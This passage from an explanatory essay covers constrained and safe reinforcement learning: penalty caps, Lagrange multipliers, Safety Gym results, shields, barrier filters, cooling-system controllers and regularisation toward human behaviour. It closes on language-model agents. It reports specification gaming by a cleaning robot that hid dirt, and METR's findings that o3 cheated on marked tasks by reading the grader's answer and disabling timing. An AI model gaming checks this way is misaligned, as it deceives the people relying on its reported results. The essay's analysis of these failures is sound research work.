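J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_Cᵢ(π) is its expected total of cost i, and dᵢ is the limit on that cost.

With a limit of 0.10, the car's best policy is to drive recklessly on one trip in five and briskly on the others. Its incident rate is then 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, and it earns 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 12 = 12.6. Driving briskly all the time would halve the incidents and lower its reward by only 0.6 points, but the car uses its whole allowance because it earns no reward for staying below the limit.

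No fixed penalty would reliably produce this policy. At a penalty of exactly 12, brisk and reckless driving both score 11.4, as does any mixture of the two, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them. Brisk and cautious driving tie in the same way at a penalty of 40, and at any other penalty one pure style scores highest. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, uses a similar example to show that the best policy under a cap may have to act at random. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that an agent with K limits on long-run averages never needs to randomise in more than K situations.

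A company would struggle to defend a car that decides at random whether to drive recklessly. The blog post raises the same objection to random policies for websites and autonomous driving, where people want decisions they can explain and reproduce. But it also proves that even checking whether any non-random policy satisfies the limits can be computationally intractable.

A limit on the average also doesn't control who suffers the incidents. The car could meet it even if every incident happened outside the same school. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists stricter versions, including limits on the probability of a bad total, on the average of the worst outcomes, and on the expected cost in each situation. If the delivery company applied its limit of 0.10 to every trip instead of the average, the car would have to drive briskly and would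 earn 12.

A cap has a clear advantage over a penalty when the rewards change. If reckless driving starts earning 18 points, the car under the cap still has 0.10 incidents per trip, while the car with a penalty of 20 goes from 0.05 to 0.30. Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training an agent, and that even a penalty that produces a safe final policy doesn't keep the agent safe while it is learning.

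### A penalty that adjusts itself

To train an agent under a cap, many researchers turn the cap back into a penalty and let the training program adjust it. For one limit, they use

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The agent tries to maximise L. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of cost. The program raises λ when the cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the cost is under d, but never below zero.

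In the delivery example, let λ start at zero and change after each round of training by ten times the difference between the incident rate and 0.10. Suppose the car drives recklessly whenever reckless and brisk driving tie. It begins by driving recklessly, with a rate of 0.30, so λ rises by 2 per round until it reaches 14. The car then switches to brisk driving, its rate falls to 0.05, and λ falls by 0.5 per round. After four rounds λ is back at 12, where the two styles tie, so the car drives recklessly for one round and λ returns to 14. Over each cycle of five rounds the average rate is exactly 0.10, but the rate in any single round is either 0.30 or 0.05. If training stops in a reckless round, the company gets a car that always drives recklessly.

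The blog post describes the same oscillation and recommends adjusting λ much faster than the policy, so that the policy changes gradually while the penalty keeps up. According to the post, papers did the opposite, with few known exceptions. It also reports that even the recommended version oscillates and converges slowly in a very simple example.

The multiplier removes the need to guess the size of the penalty, but the agent still maximises reward minus a penalty. It gives incidents just enough weight to meet the limit. After training, the multiplier is gone and the car follows the policy it learned, so the limit holds only as far as the roads resemble those it trained on.

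### Testing caps in Safety Gym

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to meet the limits, not only the final one. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), makes many small changes to the policy. Before each change, it estimates the effect on the reward and on the costs, and picks the change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated costs within their limits. They proved that the cost after such a change satisfies

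J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest change allowed in one step, measured as a KL divergence, and ε is the most that the new choice of action changes the expected cost in any situation. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a shared set of simulated tasks for testing such methods. A robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding things scattered around it, such as marked danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The robot is either a point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels or a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each unsafe step adds 1 to a count kept separate from the reward. Ray and colleagues allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step attempt.

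They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with no information about the cost, and compared these with CPO and with versions of PPO and TRPO that adjusted a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives averages over 18 environments as a fraction of PPO's result. "Excess cost" is the amount above the limit of 25.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
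| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The agents without a limit did their tasks well and went through the hazards, which is direct evidence that they disregarded a harm that wasn't scored. But Ray and colleagues put the hazards in the agents' way, so we can't infer much about ordinary tasks from the size of the effect.

CPO did much worse at meeting the limit than the simpler multiplier methods, a result that contradicted the 2017 paper. Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, attributed this to errors in CPO's estimates and to harder environments. They had also left out a component that the original experiments used to predict failures. They tuned the methods by hand and used only three random seeds per environment, so the ranking is less certain than the general pattern.

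The multiplier methods met the limit by giving up most of the reward. With Doggo, their rewards were 0 and 0.05 times PPO's. PPO, trained without a limit, had learned to walk and reach the goals, so the robot's body was capable of the task. Learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time was apparently too hard. Sony AI's heavily penalised car failed similarly when it pulled over and waited.

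Later benchmarks show how much the cost of a limit depends on the robot. *GUARD* (2023) includes a task in which robots reach goals while avoiding eight "ghosts":

| Robot | Reward and cost, TRPO with no limit | With multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.0 and 6.8 | 26.3 and 2.1 | 26.5 and 2.6 |
| Walker | 63.2 and 9.9 | 33.3 and 2.5 | 60.1 and 9.2 |
| Arm | 94.7 and 35.7 | 15.5 and 7.5 | 114.9 and 15.2 |

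The point robot avoided most of the harm without losing reward, because it had gained nothing by hitting ghosts, much like the agents in adventure stories that chose cruelty for little advantage. The walker lost almost half its reward under the multiplier, while CPO preserved the reward but barely reduced the cost. With the arm, CPO cut the cost by more than half and still earned more reward than the agent with no limit.

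Newer methods have joined these two, but the trade-off between safety and reward has persisted. *ROSARL* (2023) replaces the reward in unsafe states with an automatically chosen penalty. On one of the original Safety Gym tasks, its agents explored more safely than agents trained with CPO or a multiplier, but struggled to earn reward at the same time. In *HASARD* (2025), where agents see through a camera, safe methods based on TRPO met the limit but consistently earned less reward than those based on PPO. Researchers are still extending CPO, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

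A limit of 25 unsafe steps is less suitable for a real street than for a benchmark. *SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore set the limit to zero and compared its own method with ten others on tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later suite of the same kind. It counts a method as useful only if the method earns positive reward and stays safe in at least half of the attempts, which is a low standard for a hard constraint. A limit of zero is easy to meet in the delivery example because the car already has a cautious driving style that never causes an incident. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to cause many incidents before it finds such a style, if one exists.

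### Game characters and walking robots

Roy and colleagues used caps for a more practical purpose, to let a game designer specify how a character should behave. Each capped quantity is 1 when the character is doing a particular thing and 0 when it isn't, so the cap limits the percentage of time the character spends doing it. A designer can write "in lava no more than 1% of the time" without knowing the scale of the reward.

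A character trained without limits quickly learned to reach its goal but broke all five of the designers' preferences. When it was trained with one limit at a time, it reached the goal and respected the limit. With all five at once, it respected every limit but stopped reaching the goal, and almost any change in its behaviour would have broken a limit.

They solved this by adding to the list a requirement that the character reach the goal in 99% of attempts. This requirement had its own weight, which grew while the character was failing and let the character break some limits temporarily on the way to a better policy. The trained character met all the limits and reached its goal. The method also worked with four limits in a larger world with hills, buildings and jump pads, though training took up to 50 million steps.

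In one test, Roy and colleagues required the character never to touch the ground. Because this was impossible, the multiplier on that limit kept growing until learning broke down. They prevented this by making the weights on the reward and the limits always add up to 1.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, applied the idea to real robots. They write that tuning the many reward terms for a walking robot often takes several months. They kept only three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turned the other requirements into more than ten limits. Some apply at every time step, such as keeping each joint within its permitted angle, speed and torque, and touching the ground only with the feet. Others apply on average, such as limits on how fast a foot slides and how high it lifts.

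These limits have physical units, and the designer can read many of them from the robot's specification. The same requirements therefore carried over to six four-legged robots and a two-legged one. For each new robot, the team retuned only the reward weight for torque. Reward functions with few terms have since worked for two humanoids, so caps are not the only way to avoid a long list of penalties. But a cap on torque protects a motor even when overworking it would not make the robot fall.

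To train the robots, Kim and colleagues maximised

J(π) + log(d − J_C(π)) / t,

with one such logarithm for each limit. The logarithm falls without bound as the cost approaches d, so the agent keeps a small distance from the limit. The setting t controls how small. Applied to the delivery car with t = 10, this formula would select reckless driving on one trip in six instead of one in five, for an incident rate of about 0.092 and a reward of 12.5. Since a new robot starts out breaking most of its limits, the team began with looser ones and tightened them as it improved. They also found a limit of exactly zero too hard to satisfy in a world with random events, so they used small positive values.

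*CaT* (2024) uses a simpler method, which ends a training attempt at random when the robot breaks a limit, so the robot loses any reward it would have earned in the rest of the attempt. The method needs only small changes to a standard algorithm, and a four-legged robot called Solo-12 learned to cross difficult ground with it. Ending the attempt deters the robot only if the lost rewards would have been positive. Roy and colleagues warn that an agent facing mostly penalties may try to end its attempt as soon as possible, as the agent that fled the room did in Irpan's account.

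### Naming the cheat

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints may only move the problem, since a designer who can forget something in a reward can also forget it in a list of limits. They reply that limits are easier to reuse. A reward for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling anything else, but a rule against hitting people applies to both jobs. They also suggest learning limits from human judgements instead of writing them by hand. Both points seem right, but neither helps with a harm that nobody has thought of or shown to the system.

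*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of a fix that works because the designer already knows what to look for. A robot on a grid of 25 squares should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts squares without visible dirt, so the robot can also score by covering dirt with a rug or by picking it up and never delivering it. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none.

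Osei then subtracted 2 points for each piece the robot covered and 2 points for each piece it still held at the end. Hiding a piece gains only 1 point, so covering one now lowered the score. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. In this small world, the number of pieces that disappear from the sensor's view always equals the number delivered plus the number covered or still held, so the penalty exactly measures the gap between the pieces that disappear and the pieces delivered.

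The result depended on demonstrations as well as the penalty. Osei found that the robot rarely discovered the honest route by chance, so half of every training batch came from demonstrations of it. In an earlier version, the training program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot started returning to its old behaviour. The paper describes the gaming as eliminated, but it also reports that the final robot was still holding one undelivered piece when time ran out. All of these results come from a single fixed layout.

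### Side effects nobody listed

Some researchers have tried to penalise damage in general, so that designers wouldn't need to name the vase, the wall and the electrical socket separately. Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers proposed relative reachability in 2018. It treats a side effect as a loss of options. Let s be the agent's current situation and s′ the one it would be in if it had done nothing. For each of N possible situations x, let R(s, x) measure how easily the agent could get from s to x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. The penalty is

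(1/N) × the sum over all x of max(0, R(s′, x) − R(s, x)).

Suppose the delivery car could take a short cut across a flower bed. There are ten situations it could easily reach by waiting, and the flowers are intact in four of them. Crossing the bed puts those four out of reach, so the penalty is about 0.4. If the short cut earns 2 points, any penalty weight above 5 will make the car go round, even though nobody specified that it should protect the flowers.

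Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, asks instead how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designer picks a set of extra goals, which can even be random, and the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a) for each. The penalty for action a is the average of

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them. That should discourage the agent from collecting resources or influence it doesn't need for the task.

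Both measures can miss what people care about. A car that forces a pedestrian to jump out of the way keeps the same options, so it may receive no penalty. Delivering a parcel that the customer opens at once is harmless but irreversible. Ray and colleagues similarly criticise a related idea, that an agent is safe if it can undo everything it does, because this rule also forbids good actions that can't be undone.

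Penalising a car for changes compared with doing nothing also causes trouble, because at 100 kilometres an hour doing nothing means letting go of the wheel. If the designers compare the present with the starting situation instead, the car has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as a gardener digging up the flower bed. If they compare it with a world in which the car had never acted, the car can earn a reward for saving something and then destroy it without a penalty, because it would have been lost in that world anyway.

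SafeLife, a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, tests side effects in a world of cells that live or die by simple rules. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on three of its tasks with side-effect penalties of different sizes. In one task, an agent must fill blue squares with living cells without disturbing the green patterns around them. An agent could get a fairly high reward or cause little damage, but not both. On a combined score that weighted damage heavily, every trained agent did worse than one that never moved.

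Removing patterns was easier, and agents scored well overall, but the penalty made little difference below a weight of about 0.35. Above that, the agents first got worse at the task, then became safe by giving it up. The three driving styles suggest why there may be no good middle setting. If the delivery car had never learned to drive briskly, a penalty below about 16.7 would select reckless driving and a higher one would select cautious driving. No weight can select a style the agent hasn't learned, which is why Gran Turismo Sophy needed more skill as well as better penalties.

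In the third task, agents had to find an exit and could cross either a region of fragile green patterns or one of yellow patterns that soon recovered from any disturbance. Larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but the agents did not reliably learn to choose the yellow region at any setting. The penalty measured the damage correctly, but the agents still failed to learn which patterns were fragile.

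For the game characters and walking robots, designers could name each limit, the simulator detected every breach, and the agent could tell lava from grass or a fast joint from a slow one. Under those conditions, a cap has been a reliable way to add a limit to an objective, provided that the agent can also find a useful policy within the cap. The consistent routes that UPS wanted from ORION would have been much harder to express as a cap.

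## Does it work to block actions or keep the agent close to human behaviour?

Penalties and caps change what an agent learns to do. Engineers can also leave the objective unchanged and restrict the agent's actions, either by checking each action before it takes effect or by keeping the agent close to what people already do, as UPS did when it kept ORION's routes close to the company's existing ones.

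### Checking each action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls a program that checks actions a shield. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds so that it doesn't wear out. One to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre a second flows out.

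The shield has to act well before the tank is full. After opening the valve, the agent can't close it for three seconds, and six litres may flow in while none flow out. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. It also opens the valve when the water gets too low and keeps it open until the level is back to 4 litres.

A program computes these thresholds by treating the problem as a game in which the agent chooses the valve setting and an opponent chooses the worst flows that the model allows. The program finds every situation from which the agent can stay safe for ever, and the shield blocks only the actions that might lead out of that set. The game for the tank has 602 situations, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

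The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement works even on an agent that has finished training, but the agent may never learn the limit. If the training program credits the agent's unsafe proposal with the replacement's reward, training does not discourage that proposal. Even if the program punishes unsafe proposals, the trained agent may still make some. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that a shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training.

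In their experiments, a simulated car learning to drive round a block without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster. In a small grid world, an agent with a large penalty for unsafe moves and no shield never reached the best score, while a shielded agent did. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a shield that made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out didn't affect how well the agent played. But that shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent played from pictures of the screen.

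### A filter for a braking car

A shield of this kind works on a finite list of situations. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as speed, engineers often use a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state that is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. In the simplest version, the filter allows only actions for which

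dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin h can shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never drops below zero. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the agent proposed. It changes nothing while the agent is well clear of the limit.

Suppose the delivery car is D metres behind a parked van, travelling at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by b = 4 metres per second every second. It needs v²/2b metres to stop, so the designer can use

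h = D − v²/2b.

Putting this into the inequality gives the highest acceleration the filter will allow, b(αh/v − 1). At 10 metres per second, with α = 1, the limits are

| Distance to the van | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5 m | 20 m | 4 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | −2 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

If the car is driving at a steady speed, the filter first intervenes at 22.5 metres and then makes the car brake harder as it gets closer.

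All of this depends on the value of b. If rain halves the brakes' power, the car needs 25 metres to stop, but the filter still doesn't intervene until the van is 22.5 metres away. Even at full braking, the car would then hit the van at more than 3 metres per second. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how these filters behave when the model is somewhat wrong, and Ames and colleagues point out that a well-designed filter steers a system back if noise pushes it out of the safe set. That helps a car that has drifted slightly out of its lane, but it can't undo a collision. A designer could assume weaker brakes from the start, much as robust optimisation assumes the worst value of an uncertain number, but the car would then brake earlier on dry days too.

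The filter also needs sensors that can measure the limit. If the van hides a cyclist from the sensors, the cyclist doesn't change D. A filter on distance also won't stop the car from splashing pedestrians, because nobody has defined an h for puddles.

### Cooling data centres and commercial buildings

Google has used several layers of checks on an optimiser that controls the cooling in some of its data centres (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes the optimiser reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of different settings and looks for those that will use the least energy.

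Google's data centre AI first discards any action whose effects it can't predict with confidence, then checks the rest against a list of limits from the data centre's operators. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own list. If the AI still breaks a limit, the plant switches to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, and the older rule-based controls then resume. Google kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for more safety.

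When the system took over direct control, the data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before. Nine months later, the saving was about 30%. These are Google's own before-and-after figures, so other changes at the data centres may account for some of the saving.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer comparison, made in two commercial buildings with Trane, a supplier of building controls. The researchers' agent and Trane's rule-based program ran each cooling plant on alternate days for three months. After adjusting for the weather and the demand for cooling, the researchers found that the agent used 9% less energy than Trane's program in one building and 13% less in the other.

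The agent controlled 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running, under 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. At each step, the program

1. generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all 59 limits on actions
2. uses ten neural networks to predict the energy use and the 24 limited readings for each combination
3. discards any combination whose predicted reading would break a limit, after adding a margin for disagreement among the networks
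4. usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, also allowing for that disagreement, and one time in 20 tries a promising but uncertain one.

The limits on actions always hold, because the program excludes any combination that breaks one. The limits on readings hold only if the predictions are right, and in practice the agent broke them about as often as Trane's program did. If no combination is left, or the agent breaks a limit by too much, the rule-based program takes over and a person has to flip a switch to return control to the agent.

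The predictions covered only the next 15 minutes, which was too short for deciding how many chillers (the machines that cool the water) to run. To prevent wear, a chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so the team left that decision to hand-written rules.

Writing the limits took a lot of work. A building's manager could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, just as the Gran Turismo stewards could recognise bad driving, but had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that Trane's program was taking. Luo and colleagues had considered using penalties instead, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large they should be.

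The agent also learned the difference between two sensors' readings. The water supply had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) as measured by a main sensor, and a chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher. The agent therefore set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45°F. This was a sensible way to save energy if the main sensor was right, but if that sensor had been reading two degrees too low, the water would have been too warm while appearing to be within the limit.

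*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the system may have used predictive control, a form of planning, instead. This matters little for Byrnes's claim, which also covers planning.

### Staying close to what people do

Even a list of 83 limits protects only what somebody put on it. People respect many limits that nobody has written down, so an agent that imitates people can learn some of these limits. But imitation often fails in rare situations, where there are few examples to copy. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018) found that 30 million examples of human driving weren't enough to train a car by plain imitation. They added examples of driving gone wrong, and penalties for undesirable events such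 as collisions.

Many researchers now train a policy τ to imitate people, then use reinforcement learning to improve on it without moving too far away. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖τ),

where KL(π‖τ) is the KL divergence of the agent's policy π from the human one and λ sets how much that distance costs. For a single choice, the best policy picks action a with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from it. An action therefore becomes more likely if it earns more, but it starts from how often people take it.

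The delivery car from earlier could drive cautiously for 10 points a trip, briskly for 12 or recklessly for 15. Suppose human drivers are reckless on one trip in 1,000. Even with no penalty for incidents, the distance penalty can keep the car from driving recklessly:

| | Cautious | Brisk | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Car, λ = 2 | 35% | 64% | 0.7% |
| Car, λ = 1 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
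| Car, λ = 0.5 | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Car, λ = 0.25 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At λ = 1, the car gains most of the benefit of brisk driving and is rarely reckless, but at λ = 0.25 it almost always drives recklessly. The penalty completely rules out only actions that people never take.

### Diplomacy with and without human data

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and each needs help from rivals to do well. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves and depend on shared conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared agents that had learned those conventions with one that hadn't.

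DORA, the agent without human data, had learned entirely by playing against itself. This method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game. Two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, used a distance penalty like the one above to stay close to a policy trained on human games. A fourth agent, BRBot, had trained only against imitations of human players. Each agent played 50 games against six people, who knew that one player was a machine but not which one. With seven players in each game, the average share of the points is one-seventh, or about 14%.

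| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are about four percentage points, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger.

An agent that starts from human play can still drift away from it. An agent called DNVI began with a policy trained on human games, then learned by playing itself without a penalty for moving away from human play, and its play became less human as training went on. It scored 15% against a mixed group of other agents, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

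The penalty seems to have helped mostly by letting Diplodocus predict other people realistically. When planning, it assumed that the players stayed close to human play to varying degrees. For its own moves after the first turn, it used a penalty weight of only 0.0001, a thousandth of the largest weight it assumed for them. Three expert players judged anonymised games, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. But its only objective was still to win, and it followed human conventions because they helped it win.

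### Waymo adds a reward to imitation

Driving conventions protect other people. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy for the self-driving car company Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Training maximised a weighted sum of the policy's reward and the probability it gave to the human drivers' actions. The reward covered only safety, and the car lost points for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.

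They tested the policy on ten-second simulated scenes and counted a failure when the car hit something or left the road. This table compares four methods, all trained on the most difficult tenth of the scenes:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
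| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined agent failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all scenes it was no better, and it covered less ground. The agent trained only on reward swerved and accelerated abruptly, since its reward didn't cover passengers' comfort. In one scene it slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind. The reward also left out traffic rules, but the combined agent mostly followed them because the human drivers it imitated had.

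The other cars in the simulator replayed recorded movements and couldn't react, whereas a real driver might have braked. This partly explains why another car ran into the combined agent in 15 of the 40 failures the researchers examined, compared with 6 of 40 for the better imitation method.

In familiar situations, both the human examples and the reward guided the policy. In situations unlike any in the recordings, where the examples might have been most useful, the policy relied mainly on the reward, which covered only collisions and leaving the road. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a later driving project, partly addresses this problem by applying the distance penalty in every situation the agent reaches during 20 billion steps of simulated driving. But in a strange enough situation, the imitation policy's predictions of what a person would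 do are also unreliable.

The human policy may not need much data. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) built one from 30 minutes of driving. Researchers still want one because, according to *SPACeR* (2025), agents rewarded for reaching their goals without crashing often accelerate unnaturally or turn too sharply. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes imitation followed by reinforcement learning as the way to train large driving models, and *CLEAR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning only to correct the plans of a model that has already learned to drive. But according to *DriveZero* (2026), a project called CaRL showed that simple rewards, without human examples, are enough to train an effective driving policy if the simulation is large enough.

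### How much can a small departure risk?

Keeping an agent close to human behaviour limits the danger only if closeness is measured in a suitable way. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposed a simple rule with a guarantee. A quantiliser ranks the actions people might choose by how well they score on the objective, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities the same as they were for people.

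Suppose one human action in 1,000 is disastrous and the agent samples from the tenth of human actions that its objective scores highest. In the worst case, all the disastrous actions fall within that tenth and make up one in 100 of it. More generally, if the agent samples from the top fraction q, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm people would cause, whatever its objective leaves out. A maximiser has no such bound, because it always takes the highest-scoring action, even if that action is disastrous.

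The bound applies to each choice separately. After 100 independent choices with a 1% risk each, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. To limit the risk of a whole day's work, the agent would have to sample from whole days of human behaviour, and the designer would need to know how many of those days end in disaster.

A KL penalty gives much weaker protection against rare disasters. The agent that samples from the best tenth has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from human behaviour. If designers only capped the KL divergence at 2.3, an agent could take the one-in-1,000 action 43% of the time. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an action has become, so making one rare action far more likely raises the divergence only a little.

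Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a penalty on KL divergence from human behaviour fails to stop an agent from exploiting scoring errors. Suppose an error gives 10,000 points to a worthless action that people take one time in a million, while ordinary actions score about 10. An agent that takes this action 1% of the time raises its average score from 10 to about 110, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with size, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence and still be no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the penalty improves results. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warned that future rewards might not be.

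Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee that keeping the agent close to human behaviour will work, because the errors may still depend on the true value, as they probably did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, recommends using the χ² divergence instead. It squares the ratio between the agent's and people's probabilities rather than taking its logarithm, so it penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions more heavily. An agent with the same χ² divergence as the quantiliser that samples from the best tenth could take the one-in-1,000 action at most 9.6% of the time. That is worse than the quantiliser's 1%, but much better than the 43% possible under the KL divergence.

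Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the agent and people end up in each situation, as well as what they do there. A driver who steers half a degree further left than usual at every moment makes almost the same choices as before, but soon ends up in the oncoming lane. They proved that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under human behaviour, and both gains are in standard deviations. If χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 when r = 0.8, but by only about 0.07 when r = 0.5. Their method reduced reward hacking more than the usual KL penalty in tests that included versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic and COVID tasks. But r describes how well the proxy works for human behaviour, and designers can measure it only if they have some way to judge the true reward.

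### Does staying close rule out new ideas?

Byrnes objects that people use reinforcement learning and planning because they want ideas nobody has had before. A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would suppress those ideas, so he expects developers to be disappointed with the results and keep weakening the penalty until it no longer protects anyone.

The quantiliser's bound shows how large the conflict could be. If one human plan in a million contains the invention a company is looking for, the agent has to sample from roughly the best millionth of plans to have a good chance of finding it. If one plan in 1,000 is disastrous, the bound on the risk is a million times that, or 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

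Filters leave more room for new methods than keeping the agent close to human behaviour does, because they restrict only particular actions or outcomes. Google's cooling system surprised its operators by using winter weather to make colder water than usual, which saved energy. In the commercial buildings, the agent ran the cooling towers harder than the rule-based program did so that the chillers used less power. Both systems found these methods within limits that people had set, though they were choosing cooling-plant settings that engineers could list in advance.

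Staying close to human play helped Diplodocus, which had to work with people who expected certain conventions. Waymo's combined agent also did better in the hardest scenes than an agent trained on reward alone. Byrnes's objection is weaker for tasks like these, where fitting in with other people is part of doing the job well. It is stronger for a task like inventing a drug, where the aim is to produce something new rather than copy what chemists usually do.

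Builders already face some pressure to loosen the limits. Diplodocus used a very weak penalty for most of its own moves. Lu and colleagues' combined agent covered less ground than human drivers. Adding a small reward for progress helped without making it much less safe, but a large one made it perform worse. Gamble and Gao wrote that, as the technology matured, Google would let its cooling system use a wider range of settings to save more energy.

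## Do language-model agents show the same disregard?

Like Waymo's combined driving agent, language-model agents learn from human examples and from a reward, though mostly one after the other. A model first learns by imitation, predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text that people wrote. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answers that people approve of and for success on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. To turn the model into an agent, they let it run commands, read files or browse the web until it signals that the task is finished.

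This makes the agents a useful test of Byrnes's account. He attributes their abilities to imitation, so any disregard they show should come mostly from reinforcement learning. Unlike the coffee robot, an agent receives both the user's goal and the user's limits as sentences in its instructions, and its earlier training determines how much weight it gives to each.

### Cheating on tasks that a program marks

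METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives rates of reward hacking for o3, the OpenAI model whose users had complained of its lying and cheating. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a program that would do a calculation as fast as possible. The program instead looked up the answer the marking software had already worked out, and switched off a step needed to time it properly.

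On HCAST, a broad set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and o3 cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests this is because o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. Both rates could be too low, because METR used two methods to find cheating and each missed cases that the other caught. An overall rate for o3 would depend mostly on the mix of tasks.

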